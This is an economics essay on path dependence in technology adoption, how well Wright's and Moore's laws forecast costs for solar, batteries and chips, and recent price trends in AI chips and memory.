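It is hard to tell from a single case whether early events decided which technology won, because nobody can observe what would have happened if those events had gone differently. Several economists have instead looked for outside shocks that affected some places or technologies more than others.

*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) uses Napoleon's blockade of British trade to study how protection from British competition affected cotton spinning in France. The war and the blockade diverted British goods from their usual routes across the Channel to longer smuggling routes. Northern France, which had been closest to British competition, became well protected, while parts of the south and east remained more exposed. Protection therefore varied across regions under the same national policy, for reasons that had little to do with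 how suitable each region was for cotton spinning.

Regions that gained more protection expanded their mechanised spinning more during the wars. They also kept more of it for decades after peace returned and the difference in protection had gone. This strongly supports the historical view, because a temporary condition changed where an industry settled, and the comparison does not require judging whether one keyboard or reactor design was better than another. The affected regions also had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

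The study is about where people adopted a technology, and it doesn't show that the industry ended up in the wrong places. France kept out British cotton goods for decades after the war, which may have helped the new mills in every region survive. If peace had brought free trade, the effect might have been smaller.

Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, studied how British inventors responded when the American Civil War cut off cotton from the South, which had supplied most of the cotton used by British mills. The mills had to turn to Indian cotton, which was dirtier, had shorter fibres and was harder to separate from its seeds. Within a few years, British inventors patented many more machines for cleaning and preparing it.

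The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell at first, then recovered to its pre-war level even though Indian cotton was still relatively plentiful. Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change predicts this recovery when two inputs are close enough substitutes. In the version with skilled and unskilled workers, a full recovery corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 2.

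Hanlon's result is good evidence for the equilibrium view. The industry had decades of experience with American cotton, yet it quickly redirected its inventions when supplies changed. By the late 1870s Britain was again buying most of its cotton from the United States, so the wartime switch did not lock the mills into Indian cotton either. But prices alone aren't enough to predict which machines would change. Inventors concentrated on the stages where Indian cotton caused trouble, as one would expect from Rosenberg's account of bottlenecks.

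The two cotton studies are compatible, because early history should matter more when switching means starting again. Building a spinning industry requires accumulating mills, skilled people and suppliers in one place, whereas British mills could process a different fibre by altering a few machines.

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested the effects of prices and history together. They sorted car patents into clean ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty ones, for internal combustion engines. They calculated the fuel price each company faced using prices in the countries where it did business. As the equilibrium view predicts, when fuel prices including tax were 10% higher, companies applied for roughly 10% more clean patents and fewer dirty ones.

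Past research also mattered. Companies with more dirty patents went on to produce more of them, and companies whose inventors worked in countries with a lot of clean research tended to do more clean research themselves. Some companies may simply have a lasting advantage in engines, in which case old patents would predict new ones without causing them. Aghion and colleagues allowed for this by using each company's patenting before the period they studied. That should remove much of the problem, but it doesn't account for lasting changes in a company's abilities during the period.

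These results support both sides. They also show that higher fuel prices can counteract dirty technology's head start, though a larger head start requires a higher price. In the study's simulations, fuel prices 40% above their 2005 level would have let the stock of clean knowledge overtake the dirty stock in about 15 years.

Early cars also show that a head start does not always explain which technology wins. At Teece's roundtable, Arrow recalled that the United States had something like 1,500 carmakers in the early 1900s, about a third each making steam, petrol and electric cars. Electric cars were quieter and smoother and needed no dangerous hand crank, but their batteries ran down. Arthur traced petrol's lead over steam to a few models that were temporarily better between 1896 and 1898. He may be right about steam, but the battery is enough to explain why electric cars lost.

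### Path dependence inside an equilibrium model

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) had already combined the two forces in one theory. In its model, firms make goods from a clean input and a dirty one, and scientists choose which to improve. Each advance builds on earlier ones in the same field, so the same amount of research adds more in the field that is already ahead. If the two inputs are good substitutes, the more productive one also has the larger market. When the dirty input is ahead, scientists therefore all work on it, its lead grows, and the economy heads for environmental disaster unless policy changes.

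The leading field can have a large advantage in attracting scientists. Suppose clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology. With an elasticity of substitution of 3 and a machine share of one-third, the relative return on clean research is roughly (1/2)^(4/3), or 40% of the return on dirty research. To move scientists to clean research, a subsidy must raise its return by a factor of about 2.5. If that research then improves clean technology by 2% a year, it catches up in 35 years, and the subsidy can end because scientists now prefer clean research without it.

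If the government waits ten years while dirty technology grows by 2% a year, the gap widens from 2 to 2.44, and catching up then takes 45 years. Clean technology therefore catches up 20 years later than it would have without the delay. Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that delay is expensive and that the best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies. A tax alone would have to be higher, because it would need to redirect research as well as cut pollution.

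In this model, people maximise profit and markets clear, but the outcome depends on which technology started ahead, so equilibrium and path dependence are compatible. If the inputs are poor substitutes, however, research tends to go to the technology that is behind, and an early lead does not last. The effect of history thus depends on the elasticity of substitution between the inputs, which economists can try to measure.

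Some of the lock-in comes from the model's simplifying assumption that a successful scientist owns an invention for only one period. The scientist therefore considers only immediate profit, much like Arthur's buyers. Owners with longer patents might invest in clean technology before it was profitable, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. They still would not earn anything from helping later inventors, so the problem would probably shrink but not disappear.

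Nearly everyone in this debate now accepts that early events can have lasting effects. They disagree about how often those effects leave people with a technology that someone could have known was worse. Juhász showed that past choices persist, as did Aghion and colleagues, but their results do not measure what the alternative would have achieved. The famous cases in which people claimed to have measured this have not held up well. Those who doubt that worse technologies often win still lack a general reason to think that markets choose correctly when nobody owns the better technology.

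They also disagree about what a government could do. In the 2012 model, the government knows that clean technology can catch up, because this is built into the equations. Dosi and other critics of equilibrium think nobody knows this at the start. In the contest between two learning curves, a subsidy of 270 secures the better technology if B's learning rate is 20%. If the rate is actually 10%, B still costs twice as much as A whenever equal numbers of each have been made, and the same subsidy is wasted.

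## How well learning curves forecast costs

The government that spends 270 on technology B has to estimate B's learning rate from a handful of units and then use that rate to forecast the cost of the next few hundred. A close fit to past costs is weak evidence that the forecast will be accurate, because an analyst can nearly always find some curve that fits existing data.

A hindcast is a harder test. The researcher picks a past year, say 1990, ignores all later data, fits a formula to the earlier costs and uses it to forecast costs in 1991, 1992 and so on. They compare each forecast with the actual cost, then repeat the process starting from 1991. With six years of data behind each forecast, a 30-year record yields 300 forecasts, but these overlap so much that they provide far less evidence than 300 independent tests would. Researchers usually measure the errors in logarithms, so a forecast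 of twice the actual cost counts as much as a forecast of half the actual cost.

### Trials on dozens of technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors and chemicals to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They used them to compare six formulas:

| What cost depends on | Forecasting performance |
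|---|---|
| Cumulative production (Wright's law) | Best overall |
| Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright's law |
| Time (Moore's law, general form) | Slightly worse, mainly at long horizons |
| Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
| Cumulative production and time | Large, erratic errors |

The last formula, which Nordhaus had tested, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final ranking. Policymakers would most like to use this formula because it is meant to separate learning from other progress. But the two can seldom be separated using a short record, and a wrong split gives very inaccurate forecasts once their trends diverge.

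The other formulas performed similarly. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The formula based on annual production did fairly well, which suggests that economies of scale explain some of the pattern. But annual production seldom fell much in these data, so the trial could not clearly separate the effects of scale from those of experience.

Nagy and colleagues drew a trend line through all earlier data and extended it to make forecasts. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) instead started from the latest cost and applied the average yearly change. If a shortage has just raised a price by 20%, the first method treats the rise as temporary and the second treats it as permanent. The second method gave better forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

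Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 cost forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, using only time as a predictor and just six years of data for each forecast. When they used longer records, the errors shrank by about as much as they should if each technology improves at a fairly steady rate, which is decent evidence that the rates persist.

### How large the errors are

Their main contribution was a formula for how wrong such a forecast is likely to be:

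variance of the forecast error = K² × (T + T²/m)

Here K is the technology's annual volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly changes in log cost), T is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to make the forecast. The first term, T, represents future surprises, which accumulate year by year. The second term represents error in the estimated trend. If the estimated trend is off by one percentage point a year, the forecast is off by about ten points after ten years. This error grows in proportion to T, so its square grows in proportion to T².

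With K = 0.1, m = 5 and T = 10, the variance is 0.01 × 30, or 0.30. The standard error is 0.55 in logs, a factor of about 1.7 either way. If the forecast is 100, the actual cost has roughly two chances in three of landing between 58 and 173. Two-thirds of that variance comes from not knowing the trend, so a longer record helps a lot:

| Years ahead | Typical error factor with 5 past changes | Typical error factor with 20 past changes |
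|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.88 |

These figures treat K as known. An analyst who has to estimate K from the same five changes should expect large errors more often.

Squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice what the simple formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Doubling the variance raises the typical error in the ten-year example from a factor of 1.7 to about 2.2. Farmer and Lafond added a term for these runs and chose its size to match the observed errors, so some agreement was guaranteed. Still, one value fitted all 20 horizons fairly well, which the method did not ensure.

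Volatility also varies widely, and technologies that improve faster tend to be less predictable. Milk production in the United States improved by about 2% a year, with a volatility K of 0.02. The log cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year, with a K of 0.83. For a ten-year forecast based on five past changes, the simple formula gives a typical error of about 12% for milk and a factor of more than 90 for sequencing.

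### Why Wright's law and Moore's law score alike

Lafond and colleagues extended this method to experience curves in a study of 51 products and technologies. When Moore's law overestimated a cost, Wright's law usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but few of the records were long enough to test those.

By Sahal's result, the two laws coincide when cumulative production grows steadily. Lafond and colleagues worked out how steady it should be if annual production grows at an average rate g with random ups and downs:

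volatility of cumulative growth ≈ volatility of annual growth × √tanh(g/2)

For g = 10%, the square root is about 0.22, so if the growth rate of annual output typically swings by 20 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative output swings by only about 4.5. For solar modules, Wright's law implied that the log of cost would fall by 0.1209 a year, and Moore's law implied 0.1213.

This near-tie makes Wright's law look more useful for forecasting than it is. To forecast the cost in 2000 from 1990, the hindcast used the industry's actual cumulative production by 2000, which nobody knew in 1990. Forecasting with Moore's law requires only the date. It is a little surprising that the extra information helped so little.

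It would have helped more if production had been erratic. The error formula for Wright's law is

variance of the forecast error = σ² × (T + F²/S)

where σ is the volatility of cost changes that production does not explain, F is the total growth of cumulative production over the forecast period, and S is the sum of the squares of its past yearly growth rates, all in logs. With σ = 0.1 and a forecast ten years ahead from five past changes, the typical error depends on the pattern of growth:

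| Past growth of cumulative production | Future growth | F²/S | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 10% a year | 20 | 1.73 |
| 1% in four years, 46% in the fifth | 10% a year | 4.7 | 1.47 |
| 10% every year | 20% a year | 80 | 2.58 |

Average past growth is the same in every row. If the learning exponent is 0.3, a 46% jump in cumulative production lowers cost by about 14%, which stands out against random changes of 10%. A 1% rise lowers cost by only 0.3%, too little to detect. The steady industry has no year as informative as the jump, which is another reason wartime records are so useful.

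The last row is a concern for anyone planning to speed up production, because an error in the exponent matters more the further future growth departs from past growth. The forecast is therefore least reliable for the most ambitious policies. The formula also assumes that Wright's law holds, so it leaves out the upward bias that Nordhaus found in the exponent.

### Forecasting a price and judging a policy

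A learning curve can forecast what solar modules will cost in 2035 if the past pattern continues, whatever causes it. Deciding whether to subsidise the modules requires an estimate of how much cheaper the subsidy would make them, which the curve can provide only if increased production causes costs to fall.

The log of cumulative solar module production grew by about 0.32 a year in the data that Lafond and colleagues used. If that continues, a module that costs 100 today will cost about 30 in ten years, whether the cause is production, time or a mixture. If a government raises the growth rate to 0.40, the cost after ten years will depend on the cause. It will be about 22 if production causes the whole fall, about 26 if production causes half of it, and still about 30 if time causes all of it. All three explanations fit the past equally well, so the government cannot use a good hindcast score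 to work out which of these costs to expect.

Even the first use is harder than the hindcasts suggest, because the forecaster also has to predict production. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) applies Wright's law to space launch and forecasts that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. Its central forecast assumes that payload keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010. If demand for satellites levels off, the cost could reach $300 much later than 2040, even if the learning curve is correct.

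Production forecasts can miss by a wide margin. Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple extension of past growth implied that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They correctly warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is less than half of the energy people use. Researchers have begun to test production forecasts against past data too. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (2026) does this for wind and solar and checks the method on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. A forecast from Wright's law should combine the errors in predicting production with the errors in predicting cost from production.

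### Solar, wind and batteries

These forecasts matter most to energy planners. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) tested Wright's law by using earlier data to forecast past costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. For the first three, most of the actual costs were within the forecasts' 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were poorer because the cost record was short and volatile, but their ranges were suitably wide.

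The large energy-economy models that inform international climate policy underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. Nine modelling teams produced 2,905 projections of the yearly fall in the investment cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6%, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. A system that cost 100 in 2010 would have cost 77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and 54 at 6%. It actually cost about 20. A forecast published in 2010 using a simple form of Wright's law was much closer than any of the models' projections.

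Many of these models include Wright's law, but their builders also limit how fast a technology can spread and set a minimum below which its cost cannot fall. Solar prices have fallen below several of those minimums. Way and colleagues found no empirical support for such minimums and left them out.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the hindcasts used the actual growth of solar power, while the models had to project it. A model that underestimates construction will also underestimate the fall in cost, even with a perfect learning curve. But this accounts for only part of the error. The modellers also chose constraints that all made projected costs higher, and they kept using them after prices had fallen below the limits they had set.

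Way and colleagues compared three future paths for the world's energy system: replacing fossil fuels by about 2050, replacing them by about 2070, or continuing to rely on them. For each path, they simulated many ways costs could change and added up the discounted spending to 2070. The fast path was cheaper than continuing with fossil fuels in about 80% of cases. The expected saving was roughly $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% and $5 trillion at 5%, before counting any benefit to the climate. Their 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 on the fast path is still wide, from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

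"Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition" seems to need a causal learning curve, because its fast path builds more and so moves further down the curve. The paper accepts that experience does not directly lower costs and treats it as a stand-in for effort and research. It also reaches similar conclusions using Moore's law, in which costs fall over time regardless of how much is built. The result is therefore more robust than worries about causation would suggest, because replacing expensive fuel with solar still saves money if solar gets cheaper regardless, though this does not show that building faster makes solar cheap.

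### Experts against trend lines

Forecasters can also ask people who know the technology instead of extrapolating a trend. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared experts' forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from four statistical models, some based on Wright's law and some on Moore's. They scored both against actual costs in 2019.

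The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, adds that the experts had been overconfident. Meng and colleagues did not claim that models always forecast better than experts. Six related technologies over at most ten years is a small sample, and a general shift towards clean energy would affect all of them at once.

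Both methods underestimated progress, with central forecasts for 2019 above the actual costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market changes had sped up progress across the whole sector, which a formula fitted to earlier years could not capture. In Farmer and Lafond's much broader set of hindcasts, however, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast. The energy results are therefore not a reason to expect every trend forecast to underestimate progress.

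By 2024, Chinese factories were selling solar modules for roughly 10 cents a watt, or about 7.5 cents in 2013 dollars. From a 2013 price of 82 cents, the formula Farmer and Lafond used gives a central forecast of 27 cents for 2024 and a 95% range from about 6 cents to $1.25. The actual price was therefore within the range, but near the bottom. Many manufacturers were losing money by then, so part of the drop came from lower margins and may not last.

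Battery prices have stayed closer to trend. Way and colleagues put the long-run fall at nearly 10% a year. In industry surveys, the average lithium-ion battery pack cost about $137 per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and around $110 in 2025, a fall of roughly 8% a year after inflation, despite a rise in 2022. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections in energy models are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

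Experts may be more useful for judging how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, which engineers can do even when a new technology has no cost record to extrapolate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a 2024 method that uses older technologies of the same type to convert such ratings into a range of learning rates. When its developers checked it on solar panels, onshore wind and plants that concentrate sunlight, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. All three technologies are well known, so a test on one whose history the experts did not already know would be more convincing.

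*The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows for electrolysers that the same learning rate can give very different cost forecasts, depending on which designs' production counts as experience. Suppose one design accounts for 1 of the first 10 units built, and later for 8 of 20. If only its own production counts, experience has doubled three times, and at a 20% learning rate its cost falls by 49%. If all designs' production counts equally, experience has doubled once and its cost falls by 20%.

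### Technologies missing from the data

Clancy's point about forgotten technologies applies to these trials, because researchers mostly publish experience curves for things that got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues took much of their data from such publications and say their sample is probably strongly biased. They think the famous 20% learning rate in early studies almost surely reflects the same bias.

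Farmer and Lafond made the problem worse by dropping 13 of their 66 technologies, whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record. The 13 included nuclear electricity, crude oil, maize and gas pipelines. Farmer and Lafond reasonably wanted to study improving technologies, but a forecaster halfway through one of those 13 records could not have known to leave it out.

A technology's cost can seem to be falling by chance even when it has no trend. If K is 0.1, the average yearly change over five years has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so roughly one such technology in six will appear to be getting cheaper by more than 4.5% a year. Anyone who extends that trend for ten years will expect the cost to fall by over a third, but on average it will not fall.

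Farmer and Lafond's results held when they removed half of the technologies at random. No small group of technologies therefore accounts for the results, but this check cannot reveal a bias that the whole sample shares. The earlier trial by Nagy and colleagues is better evidence because it did not require costs to fall. Refined cane sugar, which Farmer and Lafond's filter removed, was among the technologies that Nagy and colleagues forecast best. A roughly flat price is easy to predict if the record is long enough to show that it is flat. The bias therefore probably exaggerates the typical learning rate more than it understates the typical forecast error.

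Way and colleagues say that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. They apply Wright's law to the select group that improves, and use a different model for fossil fuels, whose prices fluctuate without a long-term trend. Improvement rates within the select group have been remarkably persistent, so this is a sensible way to forecast the cost of solar power, which has fallen for decades. It is much less useful for a technology whose costs have fallen for only five years.

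Even a long trend can end abruptly. In the coal study by McNerney and colleagues, the average efficiency with which American plants turned coal's energy into electricity rose from under 3% in the 1880s to about 33% some 80 years later, or by about 3% a year. An analyst who extended that trend from the early 1960s would have forecast an efficiency above 100% by about 2000. Efficiency instead stayed between 32% and 34%, because hotter and higher-pressure steam brought diminishing gains and needed more expensive materials.

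## Cost trends in chips, memory and computing

American coal plants reached a physical limit after about 80 years of improvement. Computer chips have improved much faster, and Moore's law, the main alternative to Wright's law, began as an observation about them. Chips are also a good test of what a learning curve can explain, because chipmakers replace each product soon after they learn to make it well.

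### Moore's cost curve

In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which put several components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components a circuit should have. Every circuit needs a package, so adding components at first lowers the cost per component by spreading the cost of the package over more of them. But one faulty component can ruin a whole circuit, so larger circuits have a lower yield (the share that work). At any given time, some circuit size therefore has the lowest cost per component.

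A simple model shows how this works. Say that a circuit costs $1 to make and package, whatever its size, and that each component has a 98% chance of working. A circuit of 10 components then costs 12.2 cents per working component, one of 50 costs 5.5 cents, and one of 200 costs 28 cents. If engineers raise the chance to 99.9%, the cheapest size moves to about 1,000 components and the cost drops to 0.27 cents. (These percentages are chosen to match the sizes in Moore's article. He put the cheapest size at 50 components in 1965 and expected about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component down to a tenth.)

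The number of components per chip at which each component cost least had roughly doubled every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this on only five data points, for 1959 to 1964. That is very little data for a ten-year forecast, but the forecast turned out well. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported an increase of about 65,000-fold and now expected doublings to take about two years.

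Gordon Moore attributed much of the increase in components per chip to packing them more densely. Manufacturers had narrowed the lines on a chip from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, which alone allowed about 25 times as many components in the same area. In 1965 he had written that higher yields needed only engineering effort, not fundamental research. His explanation does not involve the passage of time or cumulative output.

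Moore forecast the number of components in the cheapest circuit. His forecast became a claim about cost because the price of a chip changed far less than the number of components on it, so doubling the components roughly halved the cost of each. Carver Mead, a Caltech professor, later called the trend a law. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned around it, which made it partly self-fulfilling, as some had suspected of Wright's curve in aircraft factories.

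### Learning to make one memory chip

Irwin and Klenow's study of memory chips is the best-known attempt to measure learning in this industry. They used quarterly data on 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of dynamic random access memory (DRAM), a computer's main working memory. The generations ran from 4K chips, which store about 4,000 bits, to 16M chips, which store about 16 million.

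The firms did not publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model, a firm with a larger share has a wider margin. They assumed a price elasticity of demand of 1.8, which means that a firm with 36% of the market has a cost equal to 80% of the price, while a firm with 9% has a cost equal to 95%. This is the true cost in Spence's sense, after subtracting the value of what the firm learns by producing. The method matters because a new chip usually starts with one seller and ends with as many as twenty, so its price would fall even if the firms learned nothing.

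Irwin and Klenow found an average learning rate of 20%. They also estimated that a unit made by a rival added about 30% as much to a firm's experience as a unit the firm made itself. Because rivals together made far more units than any one firm, they still contributed most of its experience.

These figures weaken the case for BCG's strategy of buying market share. Suppose an industry has made 100 million chips, of which a leader made 20 million and a smaller rival 10 million. Each chip made by another firm counts as 0.3 of a firm's own, so the leader's experience is 20 + 0.3 × 80, or 44 million chips, and the rival's is 10 + 0.3 × 90, or 37 million. On an 80% curve, the leader's costs are only about 5% lower than the rival's, compared with 20% lower under BCG's rule.

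Governments gain even less from supporting their own producers. Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, so a country that subsidises its chipmakers also pays for some of what foreign chipmakers learn. Japanese firms learned no faster than the rest, although many Americans believed they had a steeper curve. Irwin and Klenow were also cautious about policy because they could not tell whether knowledge spread for free or moved through joint ventures and hired engineers, in which case someone may have paid for it.

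The 20% average is more reliable than the estimates for single generations. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the learning rate fell from 18.4% to 1.3% for the 1M chip and from 16% to 6.7% for the 16M chip, but rose from 18.7% to 31.5% for the 4M chip. The average fell only to 18%, partly because these changes offset each other. Output rises with time over the few years of a chip's life, so Sahal's problem applies here too. Irwin and Klenow also had no data on research that firms did after production began, so some of what they measured as learning may be the result of research.

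*Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, allowed for firms making several kinds of chip at once and found less learning. It also found that learning was strongest early in a chip's life, as expected if most learning consists of raising the yield.

### Starting again with the next chip

A manufacturer may throw away as much as 90% of its chips early in production, but with experience the failure rate can drop below 10%. Chipmakers produce many chips together on a silicon disc called a wafer. If a wafer costs $1,000 and holds 500 chips, each working chip costs $20 at a yield of 10% and $2.22 at a yield of 90%. On an 80% curve, a fall of that size takes nearly ten doublings of output. Raising the yield from 90% to 100% would lower the cost only to $2.00, so this kind of learning has a limit, much as Young assumed in his model of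 bounded learning.

Little of the experience gained with one generation of DRAM carries over to the next. Irwin and Klenow found that it made a real difference in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. Seven firms with no experience of making DRAM entered the market with the 64K chip, while five established firms left. Each new chip needed its own process and its own photomasks, the stencils used to project the circuit onto the silicon, and much of the improvement in yield came from perfecting these.

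Progress between generations accumulates. If each generation in the wafer example stores four times as many bits per chip and goes through the same rise in yield, a megabit of mature memory costs about $36 with 64K chips, $8.90 with 256K chips and $2.20 with 1M chips. The yield starts at 10% each time, so learning contributes nothing to the fall in cost from one mature generation to the next. The entire fall comes from fitting more bits on a chip, which takes research and new equipment.

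An industry-wide experience curve for memory combines learning within each chip generation with the move from one generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow put a product's life at three to five years, so a government that orders more of the current chip will mostly speed up learning that would soon end anyway. The orders could have a lasting effect only if they led firms to spend more on the next generation, and a learning rate estimated within one generation does not measure that.

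### Computing before and after the chip

Computing was getting cheaper before the chip was invented. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus, the critic of learning models in energy policy, compared machines by how much calculation a dollar would buy. He found that performance had improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of performance used.

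Most of this improvement came after a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War, so rapid progress was under way well before Moore described his trend. Computers then moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and no single factory's experience could explain progress across so many changes of technology. The result fits the view that research and general scientific progress lower costs, although military and business demand for calculation also grew enormously over the same period.

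In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy and several colleagues (2011) examined six long records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which began in the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant percentage rate of improvement in all six cases, but not an accelerating rate, with each doubling of performance taking less time than the one before.

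This acceleration counts against the general form of Moore's law over very long periods. Wright's law can accommodate it if production also accelerated. But a single break in the trend, like the one Nordhaus found, would produce a similar shape without suggesting any further acceleration. Doubling times also cannot keep shrinking forever. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, performance becomes infinite after 100 years. Nagy and colleagues doubted that the trends were sustainable.

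### When list prices stop moving

In the 2000s, official US statistics seemed to show that progress in processors was ending. Statisticians tracked prices with a matched-model index, which follows the price of each existing product from one period to the next. This works well if sellers cut the price of an old chip when a better one arrives.

If a maker sells an old processor for $200 and releases a new one that is 50% faster at the same price, the price of performance falls by a third. The index records that fall if the maker cuts the old processor to $133, but it records no change if the old processor's list price stays at $200, even though buyers get just as good a deal on the new chip.

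During the 2000s, Intel, the dominant maker, moved from cutting the posted prices of its existing chips towards leaving them unchanged. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018) showed that the official price index then missed most of the fall in processor prices. They built a hedonic index, which uses regression to hold measured quality constant, and measured quality by scores on performance tests. By their preferred estimate, quality-adjusted processor prices fell by more than 40% a year between about 2009 and 2013, while the official index showed single-digit falls. Zhu (2026) summarises the finding in *The Price of Intelligence*, writing that the matched-model index became inaccurate once the posted prices of existing chips became sticky.

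The estimate assumes that the performance tests reflect what users wanted, and a faster chip is worth little to someone whose old one was fast enough. Still, a gap that large is hard to attribute to the choice of tests. Anyone who had fitted an experience curve to the official prices would have concluded that learning had nearly stopped.

### AI chips

According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the computing performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips rose by 49% a year after 2023, adjusted for inflation. The price of a given amount of performance therefore fell by about a third a year. But performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips.

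Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. If capacity is used as a proxy for cumulative production, Sahal's ratio gives an exponent of 0.33 and a learning rate of 21%, almost the same as Wright's figure for airplanes.

The match is probably a coincidence. When output is measured by capacity, one chip with twice the power counts as two chips, so better designs raise measured output as well as lowering the price. Inflation-adjusted spending grew about 2.2-fold a year on the same figures, and using it to measure output instead gives a learning rate of 29%. Both calculations also include all the gains from research in the effect of production.

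The trend also depends on how one measures performance. Chip specifications usually emphasise arithmetic speed, but inference (running a trained model to produce output) also involves moving a lot of data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models inference in two stages. The chips first process the user's whole input at once, which is mainly limited by arithmetic speed. They then produce the output one token, or fragment of text, at a time. At each step they read the model's stored parameters from memory, so this stage is mainly limited by how fast memory can supply data, and doubling the arithmetic speed would hardly help.

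*Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The choice of measure greatly affects the estimated rate of improvement. Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The same spending bought both, so the growth factor for inference capacity per dollar was 1.77 times that for arithmetic per dollar. If arithmetic per dollar rose by 49% in a year, for example, inference capacity per dollar would have risen about 2.6-fold. The price of performance would then have fallen by 33% measured by arithmetic and by 62% measured by inference capacity.

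Tests of individual systems show similar gaps. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. On paper, the newer GB300 should deliver at most 1.25 times as much inference per dollar. In the most favourable test it delivered 2.31 times as much, because its larger memory allowed the work to be divided more efficiently. This peak figure for one model doesn't measure the typical gain.

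### Transistors, factories and memory

Chips can improve even when transistors, the switches that make up most of a modern chip, do not get cheaper. At a 2023 industry conference, Milind Shah of Google presented estimates that the cost of a transistor had been roughly flat since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Manufacturers keep many prices confidential and some have disputed such estimates, so the exact trend is uncertain. If the estimates are right, most of the later gains in AI chips came from using transistors better, for example by doing arithmetic on numbers stored in fewer bits.

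Transistors can stop getting cheaper even while they keep shrinking. If a new process fits 60% more of them on a wafer but the wafer costs 60% more to make, the cost of each stays the same. Factories are a large part of that cost. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC planned to spend more than $65 billion on three plants in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. A $20 billion plant that makes 25,000 wafers a month for five years adds about $13,000 to the cost of each wafer, before materials and staff. At half that output, it adds about $27,000.

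Samsung raised its contract price for a common 32-gigabyte memory module from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November, an increase of 60%, and memory prices kept climbing into 2026. Manufacturers had shifted production towards the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which left less capacity to make memory for ordinary computers and phones.

### Scarcity or a broken curve

A price can rise because a product has become harder to make or because buyers want more than factories can supply. Only the first would contradict a learning curve for costs. Profit margins can help to distinguish them. Suppose a memory module costs 70 to make and its price rises from 100 to 160. If its cost has meanwhile fallen to 63, the maker's margin has risen from 30% to 61%, and the price rise is consistent with the curve. If the margin is still 30%, the cost has risen to 112 and the module has become harder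 to make.

The speed of the rise in memory prices points to scarcity, since the cost of running an existing factory does not rise by 60% in two months. Prices of DDR4, the previous standard for memory modules, also soared in 2025. Manufacturers had known how to make it for a decade, but they were winding down production while many customers still needed it.

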